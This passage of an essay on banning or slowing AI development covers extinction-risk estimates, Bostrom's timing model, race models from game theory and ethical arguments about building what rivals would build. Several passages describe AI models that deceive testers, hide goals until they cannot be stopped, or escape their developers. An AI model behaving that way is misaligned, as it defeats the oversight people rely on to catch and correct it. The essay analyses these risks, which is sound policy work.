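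At a 10% risk of extinction, AI fails by any standard. At 0.1%, an AI catastrophe would be as unlikely as the radioactive release that regulators tolerate from a single reactor, but the expected deaths would still be about 1,800 times those from all the world's reactors. At 0.001%, they would be 18 times those from reactors, or 800 a year. That is a tiny fraction of road deaths, and few people want to ban cars. A ban on research is therefore easy to defend at 10% but hard to defend at 0.001%, unless one gives great weight to the future generations who would never be born.

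Multiplying deaths by probability may also be too lenient, because regulators often treat one huge accident as worse than many small ones. Under a Dutch guideline for industrial sites, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. That rule is not much use at the scale of eight billion deaths, because governments applying it would have to forbid practically everything.

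Reactor engineers can also estimate risk far better than AI developers can. They base their estimates on the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and can check them against some 20,000 reactor-years of operation. Their estimates still proved optimistic, since at least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage, or about one for every 4,000 years of operation. AI developers have no comparable data on components or operating history. If the builder of a new reactor told a regulator that the chance of disaster was between 0.001% and 25%, the regulator would refuse the licence. Sceptics of AI risk argue instead that such uncertainty is a reason not to ban the research.

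### The case that the danger is speculative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are personal judgments that should not drive policy. They say a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have, and extinction by AI has neither. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. They also hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

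This is as good a reason to distrust a figure of zero as it is to distrust the figure of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the uncertainty to that over an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out an impact. Astronomers could take those measurements safely, but with AI the decisive measurement may be to build the system and see what it does. Supporters of a ban can also use the point about freedom, since a reasonable person may equally refuse to let a company risk their life.

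Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their buildings around it. Hospitals that installed an AI tool for detecting sepsis found that it missed two thirds of cases, although it had done well in the developer's tests. Organisations learn from such failures and give a machine important tasks only after it has done less important ones reliably. On this view, if an AI took instructions so literally that it would kill people to carry them out, this would become clear long before anyone gave it any power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models sometimes deceive their testers, but they treat this as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect the deception.

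The argument about slow adoption is convincing for jobs and productivity. It is much weaker for extinction, because a system that escapes its developers, or a terrorist who misuses one, can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker need not go through the slow process of adoption. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that they may be roughly right about the labour market in 2035. It identifies biological weapons as the most concrete danger and argues that events have already disproved some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions.

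The argument about testing assumes that an AI behaves the same way when it has little power as when it has a lot. A capable system with a hidden goal would have reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Nobody has shown that training produces such systems or that testers would catch one.

### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction from AI a respectable subject, offers an argument against a long ban in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure most of what kills them, including old age.

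Bostrom's simplest model gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at launch, building it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the same sum would put the limit at 33%, which is still well above most of the estimates in the surveys.

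Bostrom then allows for safety work that lowers the risk over time, which gives waiting some value. In this model, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow, and if safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch. In more detailed versions of the model, Bostrom favours moving quickly until such a system is ready and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most from the system itself.

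The expected deaths in the reactor comparison can be weighed against the deaths Bostrom counts, which occur at a rate of 170,000 a day. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and at that rate the same number of people die every thirteen years. So if a ban removed the whole 10% risk but delayed a cure for all death by more than thirteen years, more people now alive would die from the delay than the ban would save. For a 0.1% risk the break-even delay is 47 days, and for a 0.001% risk it is about eleven hours.

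Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Critics object that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, whereas extinction would also prevent every later generation. In a LessWrong comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this standpoint is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. Critics also object that the comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses the operation, but a few companies would impose the risk of AI on everyone, including healthy children with eighty years ahead of them. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more to gain from haste than the young and healthy.

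The most practical reply to Bostrom is that medicine may not need superintelligence. MIRI's treaty would allow narrow medical AI, and Bostrom accepts that waiting as long as fifty years for superintelligence could make sense if anti-ageing treatments came from another source. His argument would be much harder to answer if a ban also held back medical research.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

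Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would monitor all large collections of AI chips, and officials would track and interview researchers with the relevant skills. A council, led at first by the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A government could abuse these powers, for instance by calling a dissident's software a forbidden experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the powers needed to enforce a ban to grow. As training gets cheaper, a government that wants to keep capable models from the public will have to monitor more computers and restrict more publications, and the next powerful technology will bring the same demands. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those rules, and encryption now protects online banking.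 They also argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that if only a few companies could have AI, only their staff could study its dangers closely.

Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their plan "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", but they argue mainly that the present course is worse. If someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its owner, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history, and it might never be possible to remove them. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear sites, controls sensitive exports and restricts the publication of some nuclear research. Narrow legal powers, international control and openness about how officials use their powers would reduce the danger of abuse.

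Scher and colleagues also present the restrictions on research as a way to avoid wider surveillance. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and they don't think governments should monitor people's home computers. They hope restricting the work of thousands or tens of thousands of specialists would make it unnecessary to monitor everyone else.

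Their main reply is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence. That person has to fear either a machine that nobody controls or one that a handful of people control, and may well prefer inspections to both. Someone who expects neither would see no benefit in accepting inspections.

### Milder measures

Governments normally regulate dangerous industries through licences and safety standards. Under such a system, an AI developer might need a regulator's approval before training or releasing a large model. Scher and colleagues object that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, "including regulators or an international standards body". An aviation regulator can certify an aircraft because engineers know what keeps one in the air. Without comparable knowledge, an honest regulator would have to reject every application to build a superintelligence, so licensing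 would amount to a ban. A regulator under pressure to approve something might rely on tests that a deceptive model could pass.

Some people in the industry want a slower pace but not a ban. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the release of the most advanced models, according to CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026). Slower releases would give hospitals and power companies time to prepare for new kinds of attack. But companies usually release a model some time after training it, and a model able to escape could do so before its release.

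Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust licensing, but for the opposite reason. They think it would lead to ever tighter control over what people may publish. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents from any source. Governments could pay for security testing at schools and hospitals, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. These defences would work even against a terrorist who had no AI. A ban, by contrast, would depend on a single barrier, and if one discovery made training cheap enough to get around it, an unprepared society would suffer more.

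Scher and colleagues support defensive work but do not think it would be enough. Some weapons are much cheaper to use than to defend against, and engineered diseases may be among them. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they may in cybersecurity, attackers could have the advantage for long enough to do terrible damage. A superintelligence might also invent weapons nobody had prepared for. This last objection is hard to answer because the successful defences that Narayanan and Kapoor cite were all against human attackers no cleverer than the defenders.

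The two camps could agree on much of the defensive work, and on early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. Their main conflict is over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor want them widely available, so that defenders everywhere have good tools and no company becomes too powerful. They admit that this might make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong about the risk. A government cannot find out who is right by releasing a model for a few years, because it could never get the copies back.

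## What models of an AI race show about competition

A government may accept that the research is too dangerous and still refuse to ban it, because it expects a rival to continue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He thought a treaty would be unstable because "breakout" was too easy. Each side would fear that the other was about to rush ahead, and a country a few months behind might never catch up. Other researchers have examined this argument with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models show which assumptions the argument depends on, though they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

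### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance puts anywhere between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
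4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' caution makes no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If *μ* is small, the teams are close in ability and a little corner-cutting can decide the race.

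Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the prize only matters if the AI works. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. Gain and loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so

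*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams and with their hostility.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
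|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the risk can fall when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

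The more surprising result is that a race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the smaller its lead, the fewer precautions it can take without losing, and it drops them if a rival is close behind. This seems to be a problem for a treaty, since inspectors would tell each side how far the other had got.

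However, the teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Their model is closer to a treaty, whose members can react to what inspectors find. They conclude that a slow pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time.

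### How bad would a rival's victory be?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a team's expected payoff in the Armstrong model. For two evenly matched teams with enmity *e* and a chance of disaster *r*, it is (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*/2). This formula is enough to test the claim that a country has to build AI because its rival will.

Suppose the rival will build whatever anyone else does, with a chance of disaster *r*₀. A country that stays out can expect (1 − *r*₀)(1 − *e*). If it joins, it has an even chance of winning, but both sides now hurry and the chance of disaster rises to *r*₁. Joining pays only if

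(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *e*/2) > (1 − *r*₀)(1 − *e*).

If *r*₀ is 10%, the answer depends on *e* as follows:

| Enmity (*e*) | Joining pays if it keeps the chance of disaster below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 84% |
| 1 | 100% |

*e* is the largest chance of extinction that a country would accept to win the race itself rather than let its rival win safely. A country with *e* = 0.5 would accept a 50% chance of extinction, and should join the race even if doing so triples the danger. A country with *e* = 0.1 should stay out unless joining adds less than five percentage points to the danger.

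So the competition argument depends on how bad a rival's victory would be, and people who use it rarely put a figure on that. Someone who expects a totalitarian state to rule the world forever might reasonably set *e* high. It is much harder to see why the public should set it high for a contest between two Californian companies, though companies use the argument about each other too. (The sum covers self-interest only, and leaves aside whether a rival's conduct excuses one's own.)

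### Two games that are easy to confuse

That calculation assumed that the rival would build regardless. Whether it would actually do so depends on what each side wants to do if the other stops.

People who think the race can't be stopped usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that view in *Against racing to AGI*, but illustrate it with the payoffs below. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff.

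| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Country A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which other writers call an assurance game or a stag hunt:

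| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A still races if B does, but prefers to hold back if B holds back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

How much verification can do depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, A still has a reason to race after an inspector proves that B has stopped, so a treaty also needs penalties or some other way to change the payoffs. In the assurance game, evidence that B has stopped is enough, and it need not be conclusive. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so A holds back whenever *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman chose these numbers only as an illustration, and replacing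 the 10 with a 3 raises the necessary confidence to a half.

According to the LessWrong essay, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on the chance of disaster. Suppose a safe victory is worth *W*, a disaster is a loss of *D*, and there is no gain or loss if nobody builds. If the chance of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country whose rival has stopped will be tempted to build alone. Above that threshold, it is an assurance game. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

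*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this formula doesn't depend on how bad losing is. That was decisive in the worked example because the rival was certain to build, but here the rival has stopped, so there is no one to lose to. It matters again once a country doubts that its rival will hold back. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good. With the essay's payoffs, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will hold back too. If losing is five times as bad as that, it needs to be 71% confident.

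*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar division. In its model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm when AGI arrives. Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and a slower country still comes first one time in five. By the paper's formula, the race is then a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 30 and an assurance game if it is above 30.

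Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with AGI possibly arriving in any round. Restraint can then last even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each country can punish cheating by accelerating in every later round. This works best if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, since a country that cheats when AGI may be only a round away has little punishment to fear. Countries also have to notice the cheating, so inspections are useful in both games. A later paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds that the penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how long the other side has to respond.

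These models mostly assume that both countries estimate the danger alike, which is a large assumption when experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If Washington puts the chance of disaster at 20%, Beijing puts it at 1%, and both consider disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, only Washington would hold back in return for a promise from the other side. Beijing would want to build even with proof that the Americans had stopped. Inspectors can't fix that, because the two sides disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

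### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Katzke and Futerman grant the two main assumptions behind this idea: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned mainly with survival. But they argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating, for three reasons.

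The first is war. A decisive advantage has to include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a rational rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The rival would hold back only if it did not understand the threat, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. If it did not understand the threat, the Americans would have no reason to race it. A project of that size is unlikely to stay hidden. If the rival expected to win, the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety. Good security against theft would give the rival more reason to bomb the data centres, because it could not steal the technology instead.

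Racing also makes a superintelligent system harder to control. If superintelligence improved military power gradually, other states would keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The argument for racing therefore depends on a sudden leap, which would leave engineers very little time to develop controls. A system that could defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it.

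Even if the United States built a superintelligence and kept it under control, whoever ran it could use it to overpower the rest of the American government as easily as a foreign one. Winning the race might therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a state might build the AI anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of the AI if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States thinks Chinese domination is as bad as extinction, it builds. But an inspection scheme that cut the chance of China building from 20% to 5% would reverse that decision, even if the technology were no safer.

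The danger may not deter anyone, however. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The paper's explanation is that states which see coming second as infinitely bad will rationally dismantle their safeguards. That resembles the bottom row of the table above, where *e* is 1 and joining is worthwhile at almost any risk. Some strategists do talk this way, but a government that cares about survival can't consistently treat defeat as infinitely bad without treating extinction as infinitely bad too.

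Hunter Ash, whom the LessWrong essay also quotes, objects that superintelligence leaves no room for deterrence. States can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building an uncontrollable AI is the same act as "firing" it. If a rival secretly builds one that works, a country that kept to the ban has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. The essay replies, correctly it seems, that this threshold is right only if disaster would be no worse than victory would be good. Ash's point about retaliation is stronger. It means inspectors have to catch a secret project before it succeeds, which is harder than counting missiles.

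The argument about liberal democracy gives a country a reason not to race, but individuals make the decision, and the president or chief executive who would control the system may not see personal power as a drawback. A commenter on the essay adds that such a person might also hope to avoid dying of old age.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further than Katzke and Futerman and doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A rival could steal the finished model, and AI companies are generally thought to reach only the second or third of five security levels, of which the fifth is meant to stop the most capable states. A rival could also train its own model on the leader's outputs. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They had already lowered the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous. On those numbers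 racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a government that feared its rival might race would still race. To make restraint the better choice, they look to international cooperation and possibly threats to sabotage rivals.

### Leaders, laggards and companies

Most of these models treat the two countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a lead. Each country either pauses or races, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

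When two equal states are in a winner-takes-all contest and both are fairly sure what superintelligence would take, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that both race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8, which makes a pause easier to agree on. The results also depend on the assumed 15% risk, which is three times the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. With a 5% risk, a pause between equals requires a *C* of at least 2.9.

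A lead can produce a worse situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose the leader would win an even contest 88% of the time and *C* is 2. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, because it has little to gain from hurrying. The laggard races, because its best chance of winning is to hurry while the leader is cautious. To get the laggard to pause too, a treaty would have to offer it something besides proof that the leader has stopped.

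There is a little evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found this in an experiment with human participants. Katzke and Futerman cite a wargame of a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The wargame is weak evidence about real governments, because players know that nobody will die, but it agrees with the theory about who becomes dangerous.

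Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would move the world towards a stable pause. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The race also has more than two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

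Companies race each other, as countries do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a low risk of disaster leads to perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may or may not race perpetually. Root (2026) similarly concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risk to the game between states could make cooperation possible.

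*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how competition between companies affects the speed and risk of AI development. In the model, three laboratories decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Competing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

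The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses the model to explain why the laboratories hurry. Each one ignores the danger it creates for the others, but that alone would not make them go so fast. Most of the remaining speed comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Removing that contest would eliminate over 90% of the extra risk from racing, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%. Its share of the risk is smaller if the laboratories' disregard for the danger to others is removed first. The model also does not work as intended when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because the laboratories would then race even faster than Gan assumes. Most researchers in the 2023 survey gave estimates lower than that.

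Gan's model supports AI companies' common complaint that a company can't do much by slowing down alone. Its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry benefits much less than it would under a common rule. The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster. If anything, the complaint is an argument for binding regulation, though companies more often use it to argue against restraint.

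### How far ahead is the United States?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. No other country is closer than China. A comparison of models can't include laboratories' secret systems, and the lead would shrink at once if China stole an American model.

A seven-month lead is enough for a short American pause, but not for a long one that China didn't join. The lead could also become far more valuable if AI begins to speed up its own development. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the gain in capability takes only about three months, so a country seven months behind on the same path would be less than halfway through when the leader finished. This possibility frightens Aschenbrenner, and Katzke and Futerman expect the danger of war and of losing control to be greatest in this situation.

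It is less clear that China is running the same race. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research from 2025 that found no support, in China's public rhetoric or its visible investment, for the view that it was racing to AGI. They also noted that governments everywhere were then spending relatively little on frontier models and that researchers still moved between countries. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. They worry that if the United States raced, it would persuade China to race too.

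## Whether "someone else will build it" excuses building it

Suppose a rival really is certain to build the system. A developer can then argue that taking part harms nobody, because humanity will face the same danger either way. If the developer is more careful than the rival, people might even be better off. The excuse can mean three different things:

- "My work makes no difference." An engineer might say this, assuming that somebody equally able would take the job.
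- "My work makes it safer." Founders of AI companies tend to prefer this one.
- "My country must not lose." Governments say this, and so do companies when they talk to governments.

An argument that defeats one of these claims may leave the others standing.

### "My work makes no difference"

The philosopher Glover noted in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) that few people take this excuse seriously once they look at real cases. But anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to refute. If a laboratory would train the same model without a particular engineer, the engineer's work seems to have no consequences.

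In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred baked beans. Each bandit steals one bowl. The bandits later develop scruples, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that nobody would notice the loss of one bean. Glover thought this excuse absurd and proposed that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even if no victim could detect that bandit's part in it. By the same reasoning, if a thousand researchers each publish one small improvement in training methods, each is responsible for a share of any harm the improvements cause together.

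That deals with tiny contributions, but not with people who would be replaced. If another bandit was waiting to take the same beans, the villagers would have lost them anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two gunmen who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made the victim worse off, given what the other did. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it changes nothing by itself. The set includes the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

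In an AI race, that group is roughly the leading laboratories. Each can say that the others would carry on without it, and each may be right. But this can't excuse them all, because each one's excuse is what the others are doing. Parfit's argument is a weaker guide to what one laboratory should do when the others won't stop, because his own rule for joint action applies only where each member believes that enough of the others will act too.

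People are also less replaceable than they think. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that a person's effect in a job is not just the difference between them and their replacement, because the replacement leaves another job vacant, somebody else fills that one, and so on. If a gifted researcher turns down an AI laboratory, the laboratory hires its second choice, who is then missing somewhere else, so the field as a whole loses a little capacity. AI companies also pay their best researchers millions of dollars a year, which would be odd if the next applicant were just as good.

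A refusal may also influence other people. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, calls these effects "spirals", in which an act that seems to make no difference sets off others that do. Glover thought that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". So the excuse fails for companies, and individuals usually exaggerate it, although a junior employee with a near-identical replacement does add very little to the danger.

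### "My work makes it safer"

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will push the research along faster. If only consequences matter, George should obviously accept.

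Williams thought George could rightly refuse. He argued that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that a theory that makes George just as responsible for what the keener chemist would do leaves him no room for convictions of his own. But Williams did not think convictions always outweigh the consequences. In a companion story, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams conceded that Jim should probably shoot.

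With AI, the stakes are closer to Jim's than to George's. If a careful builder could cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, that would save 80 million lives in expectation, and staying out just to avoid personal guilt would seem self-indulgent. Williams shows that nobody is obliged to join an AI company to keep a worse person out, but he doesn't show that joining is wrong. So this version of the excuse holds if its factual claims are true.

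Whether a careful developer lowers the risk of catastrophe by joining the race depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose the risk is 20% without the newcomer. The newcomer's own system would carry a 10% risk, and it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first. If rivals didn't change their behavior, the overall risk would fall to about 17%. But they may hurry because they have one more competitor. If that raises the risk from their systems to 25%, the overall risk returns to 20%. If the newcomer has only a one-in-ten chance of finishing first, a rise of just over one percentage point in the risk from rivals' systems is enough to cancel the benefit.

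Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with AI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 to be more careful than OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 as another safer alternative. Each group expected to improve on the last, but there are now four companies racing instead of one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest defence of the careful builder. He argues that Anthropic makes its rivals safer by example, in a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the sum above, this would lower the risk from rivals' systems instead of raising it. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field",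 but he doesn't estimate which effect is larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his assertion that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reported that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security. That is real restraint, at some loss to the company. But earlier the same month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re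 playing with our lives’* (2026). Amodei still promises that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, so the public now has to rely on his judgment. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects to trusting that decision to the head of the company that is winning the race.

### When the rival drops out

The argument that one's country must not lose was at its strongest during the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, because the feared rival was Hitler. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined in early 1944. He hated the idea of the bomb but thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one. Late that year his superior, James Chadwick, told him that the Germans had given up their project. Rotblat asked to leave and was gone by Christmas, the only scientist known to have left on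 moral grounds.

In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat explained why the others stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped that it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The scientists had started work because Germany might build a bomb, but by the time that threat disappeared they had other reasons to continue. Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, but he went on to help found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

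Anyone who justifies AI research by pointing to China should be able to say what evidence about China would make them stop. Few of them say this, even though there is little evidence that China is racing.

In June 1945, James Franck and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory treated their expectation that other countries would build the bomb as a reason to seek an international agreement, rather than as the usual excuse for building it. The Franck Report argued that Soviet scientists could repeat the American work within a few years, so neither secrecy nor a lead would keep the United States safe. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust an agreement required, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government that they could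 think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima that August, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

### The hydrogen bomb

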